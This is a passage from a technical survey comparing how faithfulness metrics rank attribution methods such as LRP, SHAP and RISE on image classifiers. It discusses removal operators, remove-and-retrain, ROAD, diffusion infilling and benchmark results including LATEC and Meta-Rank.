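Of the mismatched operators tested with Shapley values, the average colour gave the worst result. Matching the metric's operator therefore accounted for at most 0.07 of the 0.12 lead over LRP, and the other 0.05 remained without matching. PredDiff and ArchAttribute also used the metric's operator but scored worse than LRP, so how a method combines the outputs clearly matters as well.

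The lead was less clear when the metric used a diffusion model, an image generator, to paint over the removed superpixels. Computing Shapley values this way would have taken too much computing time, so no method shared the metric's operator. Under MoRF removal, the improvement over random rankings was 0.22 for Shapley values that filled gaps with patches from training images, 0.20 for those that used the average colour, and 0.21 for LRP. These results are nearly equal, but they cover only one direction of removal, so the lack of a shared operator may not be the whole reason the lead disappeared.

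The evidence for RISE is thinner. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) tested two versions of RISE on a metric that deletes one patch at a time by setting it to zero. RISE scored 0.131 with a zero baseline, which matches the metric, and 0.065 with a random-noise baseline. Integrated Gradients scored higher with noise (0.255) than with zero (0.196), so matching the metric's baseline doesn't always help. When Hesse and colleagues switched the metric to random noise, the new ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. The two versions of RISE had been about nine places apart among 21 entries, and swapping them would have pulled the correlation below 0.9. Zero therefore seems to suit RISE whichever baseline the metric uses.

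*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) corrects RISE for out-of-distribution inputs and applies the same correction to the deletion score. On ResNet50, the corrected RISE improved on the original by 14% under ordinary deletion and by 25% under corrected deletion. The second percentage is larger partly because scores were lower overall under corrected deletion. The absolute improvements were 0.057 and 0.064, so most of the gain didn't depend on RISE and the metric sharing the correction. None of these experiments compares RISE with LRP under both matched and unmatched operators, and it is still unknown whether matching explains RISE's wins over LRP.

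### Retraining after removal

If altered images are unlike the training data, one remedy is to train on altered images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called this approach *remove and retrain*, or ROAR:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-scoring share of pixels, such as 50%, with the average colour.
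3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower is better for the attribution method.

They trained five networks for every method and share of pixels, because training is random.

In their control experiment, removing 90% of the pixels at random cut ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to recognise the class. Most of the original fall therefore came from the images being unlike those the first network was trained on, rather than from missing information.

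Hooker and colleagues found that the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better on ROAR than random rankings. The only methods that clearly did better were two that average or compare many noisy gradient maps. They did not test LRP, SHAP or RISE. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) included DeepSHAP in a ROAR test on small photographs. Accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed according to DeepSHAP's ranking.

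ROAR's basic drawback, which its inventors acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the one the attribution explains. In the earlier example, the model is f(x1, x2) = x1 and the two features are always equal in the data. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to x1. If ROAR removes x1, the retrained model can learn to use x2 with no loss of accuracy, so the attribution gets the worst possible result. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class remains in the data, and a model may use only part of it.

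*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example of the opposite error. The data has two independent features, and the label always equals the first. An attribution method that always ranks the first feature highest, without consulting the model, gets the best possible ROAR result. It would get the same result even for a badly trained model that relied on the second feature.

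### Leaks through the shape of the removed region

Another problem with retraining is that the pattern of missing pixels can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, ROAR blanks it out, and the retrained network can classify the picture from the position of the blank. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the attribution a poor score.

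Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak with mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would add if the altered image were already known. If every removed pixel has the same conspicuous colour, the altered image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and the mask's class information counts in full.

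The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks from CIFAR-10 photographs, without the pixel values. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. High accuracy lowers a method's score under MoRF removal but raises it under LeRF removal, so the leak can also make the two orders disagree. That version of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four under MoRF and first under LeRF.

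*Remove and debias* (ROAD) makes the removed pixels harder to detect by setting each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their averages depend on each other, so ROAD solves all the equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averaging.

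Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the MoRF and LeRF results rose from −0.01 with a fixed colour to 0.61 with ROAD's infilling. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 to 0.84 under MoRF and from 0.09 to 0.94 under LeRF. Because retraining made little difference with this infilling, ROAD skips it, which cut the time to test one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. But the eight methods were all variants of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, so the gain in consistency may not extend to LRP, SHAP and RISE.

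*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD, running it on three ImageNet classifiers as a check against leakage. ROAD suits images because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a removed pixel can be estimated by averaging those around it. The columns of a loan application have no such neighbours, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) objects that ROAD can't be applied to data other than images.

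### A preference for blurry maps

Song and colleagues found that blurring a map usually improves its result on both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred nine kinds of map, including random maps and an edge detector's output, without using the model or the photograph. Testing these on three image datasets, with three different fractions of pixels removed, gave 81 comparisons. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 and the ROAD result in 78. A second kind of smoothing, which spreads the highest scores to nearby pixels, did almost as well.

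They argue that blurring a map cannot add information about the model, so a better result after blurring doesn't show that the explanation is better. The premise is correct, but the quality of an explanation depends on more than the information it contains. Flipping the sign of every score loses no information either, yet a good metric should penalise it. Blurring might also average out noise and make each region's score more accurate.

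Their simpler experiment is harder to rebut. They removed half of each bird photograph, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle, and retrained the model. Accuracy was 71% after removing the pixels and 28% after removing the rectangle. Neither ranking depends on the model, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the removed region. A connected region is much harder to reconstruct from the rest of the image than scattered pixels are.

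RISE produces smooth maps, and Kernel SHAP usually scores whole superpixels, so removing the pixels that either method scores highest would tend to remove connected regions. LRP's pixel-level scores, by contrast, can be scattered. Song and colleagues tested none of the three methods, but the likely direction of the bias is clear. Averaging every map over the same patches before ranking the patches could reduce this bias.

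### Painting in new content

An image generator can fill the removed region with realistic content, which keeps the altered image closer to the training data. Blücher and colleagues found unexpected support for this approach using a vision transformer, which can process a photograph with some patches left out entirely. Its confidence and internal activations were similar whether the patches were left out or filled in by a diffusion model, even though the two procedures have little in common.

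But realistic infilling can put back the evidence the test is meant to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful attribution marks the snow, but when the metric removes it, the generator uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow. The output barely changes, so the faithful attribution fails the test. They also show that a random mask and a structured one can lead to nearly the same reconstruction, and so would get similar deletion scores.

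Using a generator to fill in removed features from the remaining ones is another form of the conditional value function from the discussion of Shapley values. Suppose the model is f(x1, x2) = x1 and the two features always have equal values. A generator that fills in x1 from x2 always restores the correct value, so removing x1 doesn't change the output, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

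In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) use Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to paint the classifier's second-ranked class into the top 10% to 50% of patches by attribution. Specifying the class avoids repainting the same content. The attribution succeeds only if the prediction switches to that class. They then reduce the credit if the new evidence lies outside both the painted region and the area that already supported the second class.

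Cohen and colleagues report that deletion, blurring and the average colour often failed to distinguish real attributions from random ones, while their metric separated them clearly. The ranking also changed for convolutional networks: the usual operators ranked SmoothGrad first, while the new metric ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad first. The researchers suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered maps had benefited from out-of-distribution effects.

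However, their metric measures something slightly different, because a region can be a convenient place to paint a cat without being the reason the classifier predicted "dog". A large central area might score well just because it is easy to paint a cat there. The test also works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw. In a user study, the metric's ranking matched people's preferences better than the alternatives did, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

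Simpler infilling doesn't remove every artefact. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* describes a pixel-flipping test that used simple inpainting on two classifiers. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier score fell by far the fastest at first and then levelled off, which the review links to adversarial examples, inputs in which tiny changes mislead a network. LRP and a method that hides one region at a time did not show this pattern.

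### Training with one patch missing

Hesse and colleagues also train on altered images, but they choose the alterations without using any attributions. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the classifier with one random patch set to zero in half of the images. To score an attribution method, they delete each patch in turn, record how much the class's logit falls, and compute the rank correlation between these falls and the patches' summed attribution scores. They can use the same fine-tuned network to evaluate every method, and the choice of patch cannot reveal the class because it is random.

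They ranked 23 methods. For ResNet50, the results on their metric and on two others were:

| Method | Removing patches one after another | One patch removed, no fine-tuning | One patch removed, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated Gradients, noise baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
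| Gradient times input | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Higher is better in every column. RISE scores well above Integrated Gradients when patches are removed one after another, but below it when only one is removed. This reversal already appears in the middle column, so it comes from removing a single patch, not from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made a smaller difference. The full rankings in the last two columns have a rank correlation of 0.89, although fine-tuning did move Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline ahead of Grad-CAM.

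On a vision transformer, a version of LRP tied for first with Integrated Gradients. On ResNet50, the only closely related method tested was gradient times input, which is a poor substitute for the LRP rules people usually choose for image classifiers.

The metric depends little on the baseline. Its rankings with a zero baseline and with a blurred-image baseline had a correlation of 0.96. Fine-tuning ResNet50 takes about seven hours and alters the network people want explained, though the change looks small. Fine-tuning shifted the probability of the correct class by 0.049 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.133 between ResNet50 and VGG-16.

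The restriction to single patches is more serious. As with sensitivity-1, it makes the leave-one-out scores the best possible attribution, so the 0-rule would beat the Shapley values in the running example. Hesse and colleagues accept the restriction as one of several reasonable simplifications. The metric may also put perturbation-based methods at a disadvantage. The network has been fine-tuned to handle one missing patch in 16, but RISE hides about half the image, so the inputs used to produce its map are out of distribution while those used by the metric are not.

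### A baseline made for the model

Picard and colleagues propose an image in which the network detects as little as possible. They start with an image that has the average frequency content of the dataset and adjust it until the activations feeding the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. Only the constant terms of the last layer then determine the output. The resulting image differs between networks because it depends on what each network has learned.

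This baseline removed more information for a given distance from the training data than the ready-made ones. It needs no retraining, and because it doesn't depend on the photograph, it can't put the snow back. But the optimisation may not find the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. An image that is neutral as a whole also might not be neutral when a piece of it is placed inside a photograph, with a visible border. And a better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of methods is more faithful.

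### Does combining both directions solve the problem?

Blücher and colleagues looked for a measure that depends less on the operator, rather than for the right operator. They built 40 set-ups from five ways of filling in removed pixels, four numbers of superpixels and two versions of ResNet50, and ranked LRP, several gradient methods and a random baseline on 100 photographs. MoRF removal gave 17 different rankings and LeRF removal gave 23, so an advocate of almost any method could have found a set-up that favoured it.

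Symmetric relevance gain reduced these to seven rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods near the bottom. Across the 40 set-ups, LRP's score also varied less with this measure, with a variance of 0.0005, compared with 0.011 with MoRF and 0.013 with LeRF. The filling method affected reliability most, followed by the number of superpixels and the network, while the shape of the superpixels had little effect.

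Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 methods, 10 baselines and 14,000 attributions, and found that the ranking still changed with the baseline. They describe the combined measure as no more stable than deletion or insertion. They attribute the difference from the earlier study to its lack of baselines that remove a lot of information.

The number of methods could matter too, because twelve methods can swap places in many more ways than six, especially if their scores are close. In Blücher and colleagues' benchmark, even the plain gradient was 0.10 behind LRP, a gap that is hard to reverse.

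The linear example shows why combining the directions can't always remove the effect of the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), the symmetric relevance gain is 11 − 10 = 1 for the order with x1 first and −1 for the order with x2 first. With (3, 0), the gains are −2 and 2. Changing the baseline changes what each feature contributes, and subtracting one area from the other cannot cancel that change. Symmetric relevance gain is therefore a good reason to trust a large gap that persists across several operators, such as LRP's lead over gradient times input, but the choice of operator can still matter when two methods are close.

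## Results on image classifiers

Few benchmarks on image classifiers include LRP, SHAP and RISE together. LATEC, a 2024 benchmark from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, covers LRP and three versions of SHAP, while Møller and colleagues tested RISE and Gradient SHAP. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2023) and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) tested LRP and RISE without SHAP. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues) included only LRP of the three, as did *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, which covers aerial and satellite images.

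Comparing all three methods therefore means combining studies. If one study ranks SHAP above LRP and another ranks RISE above SHAP, we can conclude that RISE is better than LRP only if a ranking found with one network, dataset and metric also holds with others.

### Whether a ranking carries over

Duan and colleagues (2024) used their Meta-Rank benchmark to compare LRP with seven other methods that work backwards through a network. They tested the methods on 13 combinations of a convolutional network and a dataset. The datasets were ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes), Places-365 (scenes) and NWPU-RESISC45 (aerial photographs). For each combination they removed pixels and measured the loss of classification accuracy, once with the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) and once with the least relevant first (LeRF). This gave 26 test cases, each with its own ranking of the eight methods.

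They then used three networks and three datasets to compute the rank correlation between pairs of cases that differed in one respect, and counted a correlation above 0.8 as strong.

| What differed between the two cases | Pairs compared | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| MoRF or LeRF removal | 9 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.8 is a strict threshold for eight methods. If one method falls from first to fifth and the other seven keep their order, the correlation drops to 0.76. Some of the remaining pairs agreed moderately, but an individual method's rank could change a lot. On ImageNet with MoRF removal, LRP ranked last for Inception-v4 but much higher for ResNet-18 and VGG-19.

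Random error is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Duan and colleagues also ranked the methods on a single ResNet-18 after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the training data. The rankings after 100 and 150 passes were almost identical to the final one, which would be unlikely if the test were very noisy.

ROAD, which fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, did not restore agreement. Duan and colleagues repeated four cases with ROAD on two networks trained on different datasets, and found no strong correlations. This is compatible with the MoRF-LeRF correlation of 0.61 that Rong and colleagues reported for ROAD. That correlation would count only as moderate here, and it came from a less varied set of methods.

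To rank the methods overall, they calculated the share P of the 26 cases in which each method beat each other method, converted it to log(P/(1 − P)), and scored the methods so that the differences between scores match these values. Gradient times input scored highest (2.32), followed by Integrated Gradients (2.07), DeepLIFT (1.08), the plain gradient (−0.05) and LRP (−0.22). These scores imply that gradient times input would beat LRP in about 93% of cases, but that the plain gradient would beat it in only about 54%, so fourth and fifth place are nearly tied.

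Meta-Rank placed gradient times input first and LRP fifth. But gradient times input equals LRP's 0-rule in ReLU networks, and most of the networks in Meta-Rank use ReLUs. One version of LRP therefore came first, and the entry labelled "LRP" presumably used other rules.

Blücher and colleagues found the opposite order on ResNet50, where LRP was well ahead of gradient times input. They removed superpixels, whereas Duan and colleagues removed pixels. This might explain the reversal, because noisy pixel scores can cancel when a test averages them over a superpixel. However, neither group compared pixels and superpixels with everything else held fixed.

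### LRP against three versions of SHAP

LATEC uses fewer image datasets than Meta-Rank but many more metrics. It applied 17 methods to two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0, and a vision transformer, DeiT. The datasets were ImageNet, the RESISC45 aerial photographs and a set of retinal scans. LATEC scored 50 images for every combination of method, network, dataset and metric, and took the median score. For each metric, it then averaged each method's medians across networks and datasets and ranked the methods. The table gives the ranks on ten of the eleven faithfulness metrics, where 1 is best.

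| Metric | LRP | Kernel SHAP | Expected Gradients | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 14 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Deletion | 11 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Pixel flipping | 14 | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| Region perturbation | 15 | 17 | 8 | 4 |
| Removing superpixels in order (IROF) | 11 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| ROAD | 16 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of scores with falls in output | 15 | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| Monotonicity | 13 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
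| Infidelity | 15 | 17 | 11 | 12 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 8 | 11 | 2 |

On the eleventh metric, faithfulness correlation, LRP ranked 12th and Kernel SHAP 13th. LRP therefore beat Kernel SHAP on every metric except ROAD, and lost to DeepSHAP on every metric except sufficiency. Whether LRP did better than SHAP depends on the SHAP method. The LATEC team found no correlation between the rankings of the three SHAP methods and advises against expecting one to perform like another. It recommends Expected Gradients as a first choice, although DeepSHAP has a slightly better average rank on images.

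Kernel SHAP's rank in LATEC is weak evidence of how exact Shapley values would perform. LATEC divided each image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels but ran the model on only 10 masked images per map, and ten outputs cannot determine 196 separate scores. Pihlgren and Främling's experiment, where Kernel SHAP did much better with 400 random masks than with 50, supports the explanation that too few masks lowered its rank. LATEC checked the effect of settings only for Expected Gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, so it doesn't show how far Kernel SHAP would rise with more runs.

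LRP's only first place, on sufficiency, is also weak evidence. Sufficiency here measures how often images with similar maps also get the same predicted class, unlike the text metric of the same name, which keeps only the top-scoring words. The LATEC paper warns that this hardly works on ImageNet, because a sample of 50 or 100 images from 1,000 classes will almost never contain several images of one class. The problem is milder on the aerial dataset, where such a sample averages only one or two images per class. Only the retinal scans, with four classes, provide plenty of matches.

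The LATEC team attributes LRP's low ranks elsewhere to maps that highlight too few pixels and so miss important ones. LRP ranked first on all three complexity metrics, which reward maps concentrated on a few pixels. The team suggests that a different propagation rule would change how many pixels LRP highlights, but did not test whether this would improve its faithfulness. On the convolutional networks, they used the epsilon rule for dense layers and the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 for most other layers. Pahde and colleagues found that the best γ varied with the metric and the layer.

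LATEC also discarded all negative scores before evaluation. This makes methods without negative scores easier to compare with the rest, but it removes LRP's evidence against a class and leaves those pixels tied at zero. The same step could help gradient times input, because negative scores can no longer cancel positive ones within a region. In LATEC, gradient times input beat LRP even on the two metrics that remove whole regions (7th against 15th, and 8th against 11th). So the difference between pixels and superpixels may not fully explain why Duan and colleagues disagree with Blücher and colleagues. Rerunning LATEC with signed scores would help separate the two explanations.

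### RISE against Gradient SHAP

Gradient SHAP, also called Expected Gradients, did well in LATEC, but LATEC did not include RISE. Møller and colleagues compared Gradient SHAP with RISE on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. Their faithfulness score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. They used a blurred baseline for insertion and a zero baseline for deletion.

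| Classifier | RISE | Gradient SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.532 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| ResNet50 | 0.568 | 0.389 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.253 | 0.311 | 0.332 |
| ViT | 0.336 | 0.362 | 0.456 |
| Average | 0.422 | 0.343 | 0.374 |

RISE has the higher average because of its large lead on VGG16 and ResNet50, the two oldest designs. On ConvNeXt and ViT alone, Gradient SHAP would average about 0.34 and RISE about 0.29. RISE ranked first of the nine methods on VGG16 but seventh on ConvNeXt. An average over four classifiers therefore depends mostly on which four the researchers picked.

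One proposed explanation for the gap on older networks is that pooling layers add high-frequency noise to the gradient, which would hurt Gradient SHAP but not RISE. Møller and colleagues tried a published filter that removes such noise, but it raised Gradient SHAP's score only from 0.343 to 0.354. The noise it removes therefore seems to account for little of the gap.

They also checked whether the removal operator changes the ranking of RISE, Integrated Gradients and their own trained method, Ra-NEM. On ConvNeXt, they measured the score with noise, zero and blur. The scores changed, but Ra-NEM always ranked first, RISE second and Integrated Gradients third, so they conclude that the ranking appears stable.

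But in their main results for the same network, Integrated Gradients beats RISE. The difference seems to be that the check used one operator for both tests, while the main results combined blurred insertion with zero deletion. Each total is an insertion area minus a deletion area, so the published numbers also determine what the opposite pairing would give, provided that the images and settings were the same:

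| Insertion operator | Deletion operator | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | Blur | 0.198 | 0.160 |
| Blur | Zero | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| Zero | Blur (calculated) | 0.212 | 0.019 |

Integrated Gradients is ahead only with the standard pairing. Its maps tend to consist of scattered pixels. Setting these to zero adds speckle to the photograph, which may disrupt the classifier's prediction and so improve the deletion score. Adding them to a blank image also produces speckle, which hurts the insertion score. Starting from a blurred image avoids this problem. This explanation fits all four rows, but Møller and colleagues did not test it. Picard and colleagues found that the deletion ranking changes with the baseline, which is another reason not to generalise from three methods on one network.

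RISE also does better than Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt under a different metric. Møller and colleagues measured the share of the image they had to remove, in ranked order, before the predicted class changed, where lower is better. RISE needed 44% on ConvNeXt, compared with 53% for Integrated Gradients. On ResNet50 the figures were 24% and 31%. Møller and colleagues set the removed pixels to zero, so their ConvNeXt ranking agrees with the table row that uses zero for both tests, where RISE also leads.

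### LRP against RISE

Vandersmissen and Oramas, who used ResNet-50 and VGG16 on ImageNet photographs, found that RISE and other methods with coarse maps did better on insertion, while LRP and the gradient methods did better on deletion. The deletion result conflicts with the combined rankings from LATEC and from Møller and colleagues, who also tested ResNet50. LATEC ranks Expected Gradients above LRP on both insertion and deletion, and Møller and colleagues rank RISE above Gradient SHAP. Together, these rankings suggest that RISE should beat LRP on both tests.

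Their other results favoured RISE:

| Metric | LRP | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Increase in confidence (higher is better) | 9.4% | 43.9% |
| ROAD (lower is better) | 0.199 | 0.170 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 80.3% | 91.9% |

Vandersmissen and Oramas say ROAD favours LRP and the gradient methods, but their figures show RISE ahead of LRP, and LRP well ahead of Integrated Gradients (0.292). The *pointing game* tests whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object. They advise against using it to measure explanation quality because a classifier may rely on something outside the box.

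*Average drop* rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the photograph by it, and measures the percentage by which the class probability falls. *Increase in confidence* counts the photographs for which the probability rises. Both metrics favour spread-out maps. A map with values close to 1 almost everywhere would leave the photograph nearly unchanged and get an average drop near 0%, even though it hardly distinguishes one pixel from another. An LRP map with a few bright pixels darkens most of the photograph. RISE's large lead on these two metrics is therefore partly due to its smoother maps.

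Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad and scored them again. The average drop fell from 96.9% to 45.0% for Integrated Gradients and from 97.0% to 49.1% for SmoothGrad. Insertion also improved, while deletion got slightly worse. Since the classifier and photographs stayed the same, this is direct evidence that smoothing a map can improve its insertion score while worsening its deletion score. That would explain why RISE scores better on one test and LRP on the other, although they didn't blur the LRP maps or sharpen the RISE maps to check.

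They also argue that insertion and deletion are based on opposite ideas of a good explanation, because the two scores correlate at about −0.66 for LRP and −0.68 for RISE. But each correlation is calculated across photographs within a single method. When the classifier recognises a photograph easily, its output stays high throughout both tests, which improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score. The correlations could therefore be negative even if both tests ranked the methods identically. The blurring experiment is better evidence that the two tests conflict.

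Anani and colleagues found that LRP and RISE did best of 12 methods, but on a different kind of map. They labelled the top K% of pixels in a map as important and the rest as unimportant, then repeated this for 100 copies of the photograph with slight random noise added. A pixel kept its label only if agreement across the copies passed a threshold of 75%. A statistical argument called *randomised smoothing* then guarantees, with high confidence, that the label will stay the same under any sufficiently small change to the photograph. They call such pixels *certified* and leave the rest unlabelled.

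They evaluated the certified maps in three ways:

- **Stability:** the share of pixels with a certified label.
- **Localisation:** how many certified important pixels fall on the correct picture in a two-by-two grid of photographs from different classes.
- **Faithfulness:** how far the classifier's confidence falls when they delete the certified important pixels, starting with the highest ranked.

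RISE had the most certified pixels and LRP the second most when the methods scored the input pixels directly. On ResNet-18, deleting the pixels certified for LRP and RISE also caused the steepest initial fall in confidence. But this test partly measures stability again, because the other backpropagation methods had almost no certified pixels to delete, which made a fall less likely. A fairer test would delete the same number of pixels for every method.

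Anani and colleagues also applied the methods to the network's last spatial layer and enlarged the resulting maps. There, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation produced grid-like patterns that located the correct picture no better than chance, yet deleting the highlighted pixels sharply reduced the classifier's confidence. The researchers suspect that the grid pattern itself disrupted the classifier. Their evidence that LRP and RISE are stable covers several networks and is stronger than their evidence that the two are faithful. The faithfulness result they present comes from ResNet-18, and they chose their 100 photographs from those that ResNet-18 and another network classified with high confidence.

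### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

RISE's weak results on ViT and ConvNeXt suggest that some methods work better on some architectures than on others. LATEC ranked the methods separately for its two convolutional networks and for its transformer. The ranks below are for faithfulness on images, and some end in .5 because of ties or averaging.

| Method | Convolutional networks (14 methods) | Vision transformer (17 methods) |
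|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSHAP | 2 | 3 |
| LRP | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 13 | 15 |

The LATEC team found no large difference between the two kinds of network for most methods, but LRP was one of the exceptions. Its stability rank fell from 2nd on the convolutional networks to 14th on the transformer, and its faithfulness rank fell from poor to joint last.

The LATEC team attributes this to their implementation of LRP. They report that LRP does not conserve relevance on transformers and works only with the positive-weights rule, so they used that rule in every layer. They also kept DeiT's original activation functions, which can output negative numbers, although the usual justification for the rule requires non-negative inputs. The rule also tends to produce nearly the same map for every class. They recommend a related method, LRP Attention, which uses relevance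 to filter the transformer's attention weights and ranked second for faithfulness.

LRP can do well on vision transformers, as it did in Hesse and colleagues' single-patch test and in Achtibat and colleagues' removal test, where changing only the rule put it ahead of Kernel SHAP. The removal test directly tests the rule's effect, though not with LATEC's network or metrics. LRP's joint last place in LATEC therefore applies to one implementation, and the claim that only the positive-weights rule works has been out of date since Achtibat and colleagues published their rules for attention layers in 2024. LRP's poor result on convolutional networks needs a separate explanation, because LATEC used the epsilon and gamma rules there.

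RISE did even worse on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, than on ViT, so its poor results are not limited to attention-based networks. Both networks divide the image into patches, which Møller and colleagues suspect is a poor match for RISE's smooth masks. But ConvNeXt and ViT also share other features that VGG16 and ResNet50 lack, including layer normalisation and a smoother activation function, and networks of their generation usually have more elaborate training. Any of these could change how a classifier responds when half the image is hidden. Testing the patch explanation would require changing the smoothness of the masks or comparing networks that differ only in how they divide the image.

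Anani and colleagues report that RISE had the best balance of stability and localisation on a vision transformer. This need not contradict Møller and colleagues, because a map can stay the same under noise and point to the correct picture in a grid without ranking the patches inside that picture well. Anani and colleagues did not run LRP on the transformer because of the work needed to extend it, so their conclusion that LRP does well across settings covers only convolutional networks.

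### Metrics that resemble a method

Changing the metric can also change the ranking, even with the same network, images and maps. The LATEC benchmark tested how often the metrics within each group (faithfulness, stability and complexity) agreed about a method, counting them as agreeing when the method's ranks varied less than random ranks would. The metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for some other methods, including DeepLIFT and occlusion, which slides a square over the image. Metrics can also agree that a method is poor, as most did for Kernel SHAP with its 10 runs.

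The LATEC team's main explanation is that a metric can favour a method that works the same way. Occlusion covers squares of the image, region perturbation removes squares, and both record the fall in output. Occlusion ranked 3rd on region perturbation but 16th on pixel flipping, 15th on deletion and 12th on insertion, all of which change a few pixels at a time. The team says the advantage remains even if the squares differ in size. They add that occlusion is at a disadvantage when a test ranks individual pixels, because it scores whole regions.

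These ranks fit the explanation but do not rule out others. Occlusion also came 2nd and 3rd on the two metrics that correlate scores with falls in output, even though those metrics remove groups of 224 pixels rather than squares. It may do well there because it hides only a small part of the image and those metrics remove less than half a percent of it at a time, so both measure behaviour near the full input. Similarly, in the running example, scores based on single removals did best when the metric removed only one feature.

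In LATEC, pixel flipping, insertion and deletion tended to give similar rankings, as did the two correlation metrics, while ROAD and monotonicity sometimes had negative correlations with them. A study that reports pixel flipping, insertion and deletion therefore has less support than three independent metrics would give it. LATEC recommends using a diverse set of metrics and reporting how much a method's ranks vary as well as their average. It also says that differences in the metrics' settings may cause some of the disagreement.

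Using more metrics reduces the influence of any single one, but a method's average rank still depends on how many of each kind are included. LATEC includes several metrics based on removing features in order and only one infidelity metric. Expected Gradients ranked 11th on infidelity, so adding more versions of that metric would worsen its average rank even though its maps stayed the same.

### Classes that fill the picture

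Most image benchmarks use photographs with one main object. In aerial images, a class such as forest or farmland can cover nearly the whole image, and similar evidence appears in many places. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) examines how this affects five attribution methods, including LRP, and ten metrics.

In one image, the classifier gave farmland a probability of 0.90. Covering part of the farmland with a black rectangle raised this to 0.99, and covering most of the image still left it at 0.38. The probability can also stay high in removal tests. It was 0.98 after removing the 10% of pixels that a Grad-CAM map ranked most relevant, 0.64 after removing 50% and 0.31 after removing 90%. This slow fall doesn't show that the map was wrong, because the classifier could often still recognize farmland from what remained.

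The running example shows this effect if its first term becomes 3·max(x1, x2). Either feature is then enough to add the 3, just as either of two fields might be enough to identify farmland. At (1, 1, 1) the output is still 5, but removing x1 or x2 alone does not change it. The best deletion order, (x3, x1, x2), gives outputs of 5, 3, 3 and 0, which sum to 11, compared with 7 for the original function. An average over many images therefore depends partly on how many of them contain repeated evidence.

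All the methods are tested on the same image, so a slow fall in the score does not by itself favour LRP, SHAP or RISE, but it does reduce the differences between them. Correlation metrics can fail completely, because the score may fall by nearly the same amount whichever group of pixels is removed, and a correlation needs both the relevance and the fall in score to vary. The paper recommends removing the least relevant pixels first (LeRF) for such images, because this preserves small classes for longer and balances the comparison between large and small ones better.

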